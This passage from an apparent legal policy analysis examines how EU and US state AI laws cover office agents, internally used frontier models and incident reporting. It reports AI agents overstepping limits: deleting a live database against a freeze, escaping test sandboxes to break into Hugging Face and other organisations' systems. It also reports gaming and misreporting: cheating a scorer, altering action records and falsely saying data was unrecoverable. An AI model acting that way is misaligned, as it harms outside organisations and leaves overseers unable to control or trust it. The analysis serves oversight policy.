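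The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since August 2026 and set different duties for providers and deployers, as Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) explains. Arden, as the provider, must design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI. The logistics company, as the deployer, must add its own label only in particular cases, for example if it publishes a deepfake or publishes an AI-written article on a matter of public interest without human review. It does not have to label an email about a late lorry.

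Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, even if they have no technical control over it. The logistics company therefore can't avoid these duties by pointing out that Arden runs the software.

Finally, Article 4 still requires the company to support its staff's AI literacy, though the Omnibus weakened this duty. None of these duties requires the company to check what the agent does, limit its access or know how to stop it. Other EU law comes closer to requiring these safeguards. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* points out that agents are already subject to the GDPR and to cybersecurity rules. The GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data, so giving the agent unrestricted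 access to personnel files could breach it, but it doesn't protect the company's money.

### Two readings of "intended purpose"

All this assumes that the agent's intended purposes do not include recruitment or credit scoring. That assumption is open to dispute for a general agent, because almost any agent that can read documents can also rank CVs.

On one reading, only a declared purpose counts. If Arden's instructions, sales material and technical documentation don't mention recruitment, recruitment isn't a purpose of the agent. Article 25 supports this reading, because it covers customers who turn a general-purpose system that was not high-risk into one that is. That rule would rarely apply if every system capable of a listed use were high-risk from the start. The Annex III part of the Commission's draft also says that a system whose intended purpose includes no listed use "cannot be classified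 as high-risk".

On the other reading, a capable system is high-risk unless its provider rules out the listed uses. The general part of the European Commission's draft takes this approach when a provider presents a system as useful for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will then treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

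| How Arden describes the agent | Only a declared purpose counts | High-risk unless excluded |
|---|---|---|
| "Handles email, documents and travel"; no mention of recruitment | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk, because the description is limited |
| "Does any office task"; no mention of recruitment | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| "Does any office task"; all materials clearly exclude the listed uses | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
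| The terms exclude recruitment, but the adverts show the agent ranking applicants | High-risk, because adverts help define the purpose | High-risk |

The two readings clearly differ only for an agent advertised for "any office task" whose provider says nothing about recruitment, but a company would want to advertise a general agent in roughly that way. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the question as unsettled and welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity". Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date.

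*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety test for agents, takes the broader reading much further. It argues that the draft could bring all general-purpose models into the high-risk category, and that if an employee uses a general agent to filter job applications, the agent's maker has the provider's duties.

This goes too far, because the draft combines linked components only if they serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. *Boiling the Frog* also relies on a sentence in the draft under which human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. But that sentence concerns people who take part in the decision, such as a recruiter who approves a ranking, not a customer who puts the agent to a new use. Article 25 can make such a customer a provider.

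Others think even the draft goes too far. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitral institutions, which administer private disputes, warned in July 2026 that the draft could put duties on the wrong actors.

Treating an agent as high-risk when its provider doesn't exclude the listed uses is sensible, since the provider chooses the wording and can foresee the obvious uses. But this rule fits the office agent badly. The agent is no longer high-risk if Arden consistently excludes the listed uses, even though the agent still has all its passwords. If Arden says nothing about those uses, the agent is high-risk, and Article 26, read literally, would require the logistics company to appoint a trained overseer even if the agent only books hotels.

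### How far duties on the model fill the gap

Plover is a systemic-risk model, so Arden must consider how it might behave inside an agent, whatever the agent's risk class. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Code of Practice requires evaluators to test a model with the kinds of tools it may use, and over a series of actions as well as on single requests. The Code also lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems as sources of risk. In its answer on agents, the Commission says that autonomy and tool use can also be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk.

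The Future Society, a non-profit that published a report on agents under the AI Act in 2025, especially emphasizes these duties. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk presenting the report, it argued that actors all along the value chain have responsibilities, but that model providers have a special one because of their expertise and resources.

This argument works well for a model's tendencies but less well for permissions, which each customer sets. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with particular tools in a particular environment. If the logistics company gives its agent full control of an account holding €3 million, Arden's Model Report will not cover that arrangement. Losing the money could ruin the company, but it would hardly be a systemic risk.

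The Code is also vague about the risks that Arden could foresee. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, ask what a provider must do about "foreseeable" integration into agents. They also ask whether model providers bear any responsibility for harm that arises between agents when no single output is harmful. In a policy brief, Nugteren describes such a case in finance, where trading algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes although none had malfunctioned.

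The duties also don't normally cover models below the compute threshold. If a start-up builds an office agent on a model that took 10^24 operations to train, nobody normally has to assess the risk of losing control of that model. California's SB 53 wouldn't apply either. A weaker model can still delete a folder, and it may misunderstand its instructions more often than a stronger one, though it is less likely to evade a monitor.

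### The deleted database of July 2025

AI agents can do serious damage even in uses that are not listed as high-risk, such as coding. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the Californian company Replit. By his public account, he had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones automatically.

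No AI-specific law required anyone to prevent this. In the EU, only the Act's prohibitions and literacy rule would have applied at the time, since the duties for general-purpose models did not start until August. California had not yet passed SB 53. The same accident would probably lead to a similar result today:

| Rule | Would it have required anyone to prevent the deletion? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, even after December 2027, because building software is not an Annex III use |
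| AI Act, Article 50 | No; the provider only has to make clear that the agent is an AI |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Not directly; if the model poses systemic risk, its provider must assess the model, but not this customer's database |
| California SB 53 | No; it covers frontier developers and far greater harm |
| California SB 947 | No; it covers the discipline and dismissal of employees |

A business in this position would have to rely on its contract and on general law, such as negligence. The EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover businesses' losses. In California, AB 316 would at least rule out the defence that the agent acted on its own.

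The oversight that Article 14 calls for might not have saved the database either. Lemkin was paying attention, knew what he wanted and had told the agent to change nothing. But his instruction was only text, which the agent could disregard. Without permission to delete live data, the agent could not have deleted it, regardless of what it read or misread. Replit's remedy limits access in this way, so it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

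Large companies can make the same mistake. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud services.

### Proposals and their critics

The EU could create a separate category for agents, with duties that depend on their power to act. The Commission's preliminary view is that the existing definitions are sufficient, and it notes that the term "AI agent" has different uses. A legal definition would have to distinguish the office agent from an email filter, which also takes in information and acts on it by moving spam to another folder.

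The Commission can add new uses to Annex III by delegated act, without a full legislative procedure, but only within the eight existing areas. It therefore could not close the gap by adding "office agents", a broader change that would need an amendment by Parliament and the Council. Such an amendment seems some way off. Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November 2026 only as a possible topic for its future work.

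The non-profit Partnership on AI wants policymakers to gather evidence first, through sandboxes and testbeds, "rather than advancing prescriptive regulations". This is a good argument against a broad category, since nobody knows what agents will look like in five years. It is less convincing against narrow duties to prevent the kinds of accident that have already happened.

One such duty would depend on what an agent is permitted to do. A company that lets an agent make payments, delete records or write to outsiders would have to set limits, keep logs and name someone who can cut off the agent's access. The logistics company would then have duties for an agent that pays invoices but none for one that only drafts replies.

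Whether requiring approval would burden small companies and overwhelm their staff with requests depends on which actions need approval. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, 15 of which are payments or deletions. Approving all 2,000 at ten seconds each would take more than five and a half hours, and the overseer would soon stop reading the requests. Approving only the payments and deletions, at two minutes each, would take half an hour.

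Safeguards other than approval include anomaly detection and automated logging. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that agents need this kind of technical infrastructure too, and criticise Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention. They want the harmonised standards for high-risk systems to address agents explicitly. Such standards would improve an agent that sifts job applications, but they would not bind the maker of an ordinary office agent.

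Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue for moving oversight towards the "orchestration layer", where several agents interact. This would suit a company whose purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, because the two could together produce a ruinous order even if each stayed within its permissions. But when the agents belong to different companies, lawmakers would have to decide which company is responsible for the exchange.

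An agent can also misuse permissions that look harmless. In February 2026, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, an agent running on the OpenClaw software published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. It needed little more than the ability to post text. If the person running the agent did so as a hobby, they would not count as a deployer under the AI Act.

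Agent identifiers could help in such cases. Each agent would carry a code that links its actions to a responsible person or company, so the volunteer could find out whom to complain to or sue. But people with bad intentions could remove the code, especially from software they run themselves. Jones Walker similarly objects that the people most responsible for fraud are the least likely to use AI labels. Websites could refuse agents without an identifier, but human visitors might then have to give up some privacy to prove that they are not agents.

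Limits on the agent's permissions would protect the logistics company, whereas an identifier would not help it, because it already knows whose agent it is running. A duty to set those limits is therefore a better first step than a duty to use identifiers.

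## Frontier models used inside the companies that develop them

The logistics company's office agent runs on a model that Arden has tested and released. Arden's engineers may already be using a stronger model internally, with no customer to limit its permissions or complain about its behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had entered other organisations' systems during internal tests.

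### Why internal use matters

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. The models they use internally will mostly be more capable than those the public can buy, and may have fewer safeguards. The gap could grow as companies use AI to speed up their research. Governments would then be making rules for models the companies had already surpassed.

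Companies have a legitimate reason to run a model with fewer safeguards. To find out whether a model can break into computers, a company has to switch off the model's refusals, or it will only learn how often the model refuses. The EU's Code of Practice calls for such tests, where appropriate, before release. Rules against loss of control therefore encourage companies to run unreleased models with weak safeguards. This is sensible if the test environment is more secure than an ordinary one. OpenAI's test lacked protections that customers' versions had. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails it uses in its products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

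The AI Act's human oversight rules don't apply here, because machine-learning research is not a high-risk use. Even if it were, Arden would be both provider and deployer, so it would be supervising itself. Informal checks are missing too. If 100,000 customers use a model, some will probably post about any strange behaviour online, but 40 engineers with confidentiality agreements probably won't.

### The incidents of 2026

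In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI reports that one of them, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol model, later carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 July, the company restarted its security tests, including one called ExploitGym, in which agents must exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but they obtained both. By 11 July, they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

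Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its own agents the next day.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board, out of tens of thousands in the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Many had already obtained the correct answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found it. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores.

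The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best outside evidence about the incident, but it has limits. The three investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. Fortune points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excluded earlier warning signs that, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the internet and leaving each other messages, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand how significant this was.

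After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Because of the configuration error described earlier, these agents did not have to break out. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident.

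An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions this among the cases in its tracker of OpenAI's rogue agents. According to MLex (2026), another incident, which emerged around the start of September, involved a German website.

### The argument that the AI Act does not apply

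Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Paragraph 6 exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development of a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

The argument against applying the Act to the OpenAI incident is that the duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place a model on the Union market. Under Article 3, this means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply its research model to anyone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls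 this a structural loophole that arises because the Act regulates finished models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers quoted in the European press also think the research exemption puts such tests outside the Act's scope.

Paragraph 8 is a stronger defence for OpenAI than paragraph 6 because it doesn't depend on the motive for the research. Paragraph 6 requires research to be a model's sole purpose. That may be hard to show even for a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, because the findings also help the company build and secure products that it does sell. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the boundary between scientific and commercial aims is often blurred.

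### Whether an escape is real-world testing

One reply is that the exemption in paragraph 8 ends when an agent escapes onto the internet, because it is no longer in a laboratory. This reading would protect outsiders, who face the same danger whether or not the company planned the experiment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

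This reply fits poorly with the Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions. Article 3 defines it as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI was not trying to gather data at Hugging Face, and no one intended the system to break into that company.

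Three tests from 2026 show that a rule's coverage can depend heavily on what the tester intended. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, described earlier, the testers deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, which comes closest to the definition. Anthropic's models also had internet access, but the company believed they didn't. OpenAI had tried to cut off its agents' internet access. A rule based only on where the agents acted would treat all three tests alike, while one based on what the tester planned would probably cover only the first, leaving out the two in which a company had lost track of what its models were doing.

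Even if an escape counted as real-world testing, the Commission would still have to show that someone breached a particular duty. Paragraph 8 excludes activities from the Act, and the exception for real-world testing only brings them back within its scope. The duties for model providers still apply only if a model is on the market. Article 60, which sets the Act's detailed conditions for real-world tests, concerns the high-risk uses in Annex III, and these don't include testing a model's hacking skills.

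### Whether internal use can place a model on the market

The Commission makes a more promising argument. It told MLex that internal use, such as the two companies' testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

Recital 97 gives this view some support. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing such a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

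The recital then adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The next sentence excludes models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. Without that exclusion, the obligations would cover every frontier model from the first day of training. The most natural reading is that "always" removes the exception for internal processes but not the exclusion for research. The definition in Article 3 contains the same exclusion, and a recital can't override it.

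Suppose that before releasing Plover, Arden uses it only to run machine-learning experiments. The exclusion then applies. If Arden also uses Plover to answer support requests from European customers of its office agent, Plover is helping to provide a service to third parties and is probably on the market. The exclusion covers only experiments that take place before a model reaches the market, so it would probably not cover any that Arden runs after that point. A company that uses its newest model for everything therefore has the weakest claim to the exclusion.

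According to Hardwareluxx, which cites Euronews, a Commission official has suggested a different test, under which the Act can apply if a model escapes and this affects the EU market. That would be a sensible rule, but it is hard to find in the text. An escaped model can affect the market without anyone having supplied it there. A significant impact on the market is part of what makes a risk systemic, but the model still has to fall under the Act on some other ground.

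The Commission may have a firmer basis for part of the OpenAI case. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable "pre-release" model, which suggests that Sol was already on sale. Sol agents reproduced one of the attack methods and copied some private test data into a public dataset. If European customers could already use Sol in July, the tests of it took place after it reached the market. OpenAI could reply that the version with reduced refusals was never on sale, but the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later changes to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

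### What the guidelines and the Code add

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout it. Article 52 of the Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk. A company usually knows this before training ends, so the duty can arise before release.

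The Code of Practice's tests and security measures also begin during development. But signatories use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, so it can hardly extend the Act to models the Act does not cover.

In practice, these rules apply to the development of models that eventually reach the market. When Arden releases Plover in Europe, its risk assessment has to cover risks from Plover's development, and an earlier escape would be important evidence. If Arden never releases Plover, this requirement never takes effect.

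| What Arden does with Plover | Do the EU's duties for model providers apply? |
|---|---|
| Tests it in a closed environment before release | Probably not |
| Tests it in the same way, but it escapes and enters a European company's systems | Disputed; probably not on the present wording |
| Uses it internally to run a service for European customers | Probably yes |
| Releases it in Europe | Yes, and the assessment also covers risks from development |
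| Decides never to release it but uses it for research for two more years | Probably not |

The last row is the most troubling. Withholding a dangerous model from release is usually the right decision, but under this reading it also frees the company from the duty to assess that model, even if thousands of copies keep running experiments inside the company.

### Whether the EU should change the exemption

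Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain quickly how it interprets the exemption. He thinks case-by-case assessment does not give companies legal certainty, and that the Act needs an update if the exemption really is that broad. He told MLex that the risk arises with "technological availability" rather than with public release. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, considers the Act insufficient for frontier models, particularly in cybersecurity.

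The exemption has a good purpose, since researchers should be able to experiment without first writing a compliance report. But *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their models alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, may fall under the Act. A doctoral student who uploads a small model could therefore have duties that a company doesn't have for a far more capable model it keeps on its own servers.

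The EU could correct this without burdening universities by keeping the exemption but requiring developers of models above the threshold of 10^25 operations to assess the risk of escape and secure their tests from the start of training. Very few university groups train models that large. Lagodinsky is right that the risk begins before release, and a narrow amendment would be clearer than stretching "placing on the market" to include theft.

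### Internal use in California's SB 53

SB 53 avoids most of this problem because it defines a frontier model by training compute, not by release. A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, two of which concern internal use. One is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The other is catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

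The law doesn't define "extensively". Ten engineers trying a model for a day probably wouldn't count as extensive use, but a week-long test with tens of thousands of agents probably would. A company could argue that testing a model is not "using" it, but unlike EU law, this law has no exemption for testing.

The phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms" fits the behavior of OpenAI's agents fairly well. The agents got around restrictions on their communication and internet access, and some altered parts of the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The alterations were meant to mislead the scoring program rather than people, but they would also have misled an engineer reading the transcript.

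Large developers must regularly send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries give the state some information about models that the public may never see. They are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know.

The word "any" weakens the duty. Suppose Arden assesses Plover thoroughly before letting its engineers use it, and finds that Plover can evade the company's monitoring. Arden must then summarise this for the state, while a competitor that does only a superficial assessment has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on an assessment with no mandatory minimum, companies have a reason to do the assessment badly or not at all. The duty to follow a published framework limits this, but the company writes the framework itself.

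The law's high harm threshold also applies to use inside the company. If Plover opens private files at a health insurer during a test, Arden has to mention this in its summary only if the assessment links it to a risk of harm on that scale. A cautious company would make that link, because a model that can get into an insurer's systems may get into a hospital's next. A less cautious company could treat the event as an ordinary security problem. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for incident reports.

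### New York and Illinois

Frameworks in New York and Illinois must also cover internal use. In California, Arden could write in its framework that it monitors internal agents where appropriate. New York's stricter wording should require Arden to explain who monitors the agents and what happens after an alert.

Audits under Illinois's law will cover the part of a developer's framework on internal use, so an auditor could ask for the records of a test like ExploitGym and check whether anyone acted on the alerts. Of the three laws, Illinois's comes closest to requiring such a check. Its audits start in 2028, and until then none of the three requires an independent outsider to make one.

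Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws, such as Illinois's, for limiting how a state can share what it learns from assessments of internal use. They argue that these assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, which states often lack the expertise to handle. A summary of an assessment might describe weaknesses that a thief or a hostile government could exploit. That is a reason to keep summaries from the public, but not from federal officials who already work with classified information.

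### Proposals to amend SB 53

On 22 August 2026, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models in training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models cannot get around their developer's internal controls.

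A year earlier, in August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had written to Newsom with a quite different request, that federal and international safety frameworks be recognised as a way of complying with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The Next Web describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI "once fought". Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* more cautiously calls the new position a change of emphasis and notes that the letter did not name SB 53. OpenAI now presents compatible state laws as a basis for a later federal standard.

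The proposal would improve the law because monitoring would no longer depend on whether a company expects mass casualties. But it is closely fitted to the Hugging Face attack and may be too narrow. An agent that deleted a hospital's files without reading them might not compromise confidential information. The agent that reached a public chatbot on 20 September probably would not have met the definition either, even though it had left its closed environment. A broader duty could cover any unauthorised access to an outside system and any attempt by a model to disable the tools that monitor it.

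A duty to monitor is also not enough if nobody has to act on the results. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the agents' behaviour in May, about six weeks before the attack. The amendment should require a company to report such findings to someone with the authority to stop the run, and to record that person's decision.

OpenAI has already introduced some of the measures it proposes. For its Astra model, OpenAI says it monitors everything the agents do, including their written reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. A law based on these practices would require little change from OpenAI and would mostly affect competitors that have not adopted them, so its wording needs close attention. But OpenAI's use of these practices also shows that such duties are feasible.

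Others want broader changes. Arnold and Llerena would shift the focus of transparency laws from released models towards models that companies use internally. They would require regular reports, set minimum standards for assessments, and let an agency adjust the details. Companies could combine and anonymise some reports so that the ones that look hardest for problems don't suffer for finding them. Ziosi and colleagues want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would be an internal use by definition. If a model trained its successor inside the company, the public might not see either model until the most important decisions had been made.

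Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to Pho. Its shutdown duty would have applied from the start of training, so it would have addressed internal use more directly than SB 53 does. However, being able to shut down its models would not have helped OpenAI during the days when it didn't know its agents were attacking anyone.

None of these proposals seems to have become law by December 2026. OpenAI made its suggestion nine days before the Legislature's 2026 deadline for passing bills, which left almost no time for an amendment. A new legislative session began on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any new bill on internal use will probably need his successor's signature.

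## Reporting an event in which control was lost

A developer that loses control of a model during its own research usually knows more about the event than anyone outside the company. Reporting rules are meant to get this knowledge to the authorities, but most apply only after the event has caused harm. In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since followed, and New York and Illinois are about to.

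### The duties side by side

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for deployers of high-risk systems, providers of those systems, and providers of systemic-risk models. The model providers already have to report. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that reporting for high-risk systems starts when the other high-risk rules do.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the deadlines for high-risk systems. For models, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the template and the deadlines in the Code of Practice. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) compares the deadlines in the American states.

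| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | How fast | How much the report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system, to the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Serious incident | Immediately; the draft guidance reads this as 24 hours | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The first report may be incomplete; the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action |
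| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with the Code | Provider of a systemic-risk model, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident, which the Code takes to include serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Seven items at first and nine in the final report |
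| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services or, in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Little more than the date and a short summary |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer, to the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Little more than the date and a short summary |

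OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If all these rules had been in force and had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July in New York and Illinois, by 25 July under the Code and by 4 August in California.

The Code calls for much more detail than the state laws do. According to act legal, a first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any steps it recommends to the authorities. The company may leave gaps in this report but must record them. It then sends updates every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from its monitoring.

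Arnold and Llerena list what a Californian report could leave out: how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. The Code's root cause analysis should include most of this information, because it covers how safeguards failed and how the model got around them. The warning signs that OpenAI missed in May would belong in it.

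The victim of a break-in can have shorter reporting deadlines than the company whose AI agents broke in. If personal data is affected, the GDPR gives a hacked company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, also requires companies in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* points out that both duties apply whether the attacker is a human or an AI agent. The victim may therefore have to report first without knowing who attacked it, while the developer holds the records that would explain the attack.

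### What makes an incident serious in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under Union law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
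- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident does not list loss of control. If Plover copies itself to a rented server and does nothing else there, that is not a serious incident under the definition alone, even if it is the most alarming event in Arden's history.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition's terms as undefined or vague. The Commission has tried to make them more concrete in draft guidance, which covers only high-risk systems. Under the draft, harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital or keeps a patient there longer. Harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

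To count, disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A two-day power cut across a city would not be irreversible if engineers then restored the supply, though it would still count if a patient died because of it. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include a substation that takes years to replace and patient records that nobody can reconstruct. If a company cannot tell within two days whether the disruption is irreversible, it should send an initial report.

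The Act does not require an infringement of fundamental rights to be serious before it must be reported. The Commission's draft adds this condition and counts only significant, large-scale interference. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes applicants because of their gender or ethnicity. If the Dutch firm's tool did this, the firm would have to report it even though nobody was injured, but it would probably not have to report a single unfair rejection.

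The draft also narrows reporting where other EU law already requires equivalent reports. Banks, for example, report major IT failures under financial rules, so a credit-scoring system covered by those rules needs a report under Article 73 only if it infringes fundamental rights.

### Critical safety incidents in the United States

SB 53 uses a different list, which New York and Illinois have adopted. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

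- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

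Only the deception clause applies before anyone has suffered harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable on its own, even though it could let a hostile government run the model without any safeguards. Under the Code, the theft would have to be reported within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach.

The clause on loss of control mentions the danger explicitly, unlike the European definition, but doesn't define "loss of control". Its harm threshold is also lower than the one in the definition of catastrophic risk, since a single bodily injury, such as a broken arm, is enough. The deception clause doesn't require an injury, but it sets a high threshold for risk.

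### A triage tool that ignores an override

This invented case is set in January 2029, when all the European rules apply. A Belgian hospital uses a tool built on Plover to rank emergency patients by urgency, which is an Annex III use. A nurse moves a man with stomach pain from "can wait" to "urgent". The screen shows the change, but two minutes later the tool restores its own ranking. The man waits three hours, his appendix bursts, and he spends nine days in hospital instead of two.

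This is almost certainly a serious incident. The tool behaved unexpectedly, and a longer hospital stay counts as serious harm to health. The draft guidance treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even if a human decision came between the two. One of its examples is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses the illness.

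The hospital must inform the tool's provider within 24 hours, then tell the distributor and the authority. If the provider doesn't reply within 24 hours, the draft makes the hospital responsible for the provider's duties, including the investigation. The hospital could find this difficult because it has no access to the source code.

The provider has 15 days to report, or 10 if the patient dies. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later analysis of the causes. An engineer who fixes the fault with an update that overwrites the logs might protect the next patient but destroy the evidence. The provider can fix the fault and keep the evidence by notifying the authority at once and copying the logs before the update.

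If the tool is also a medical device, which is plausible for software of this kind, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, such as consistently ranking one ethnic group lower. The burst appendix would fall under the reporting rules in EU medical device law instead, so the AI Act's statistics would omit one of the clearest failures of human oversight.

Suppose instead that the nurse notices the restored ranking and wheels the man into surgery herself. Nobody is harmed, so there is no serious incident. But the deployer's duty to suspend a risky system and inform the provider and the authority doesn't depend on harm, so the hospital can have a wider duty to warn the authorities about a near miss than the developer of the model inside its tool.

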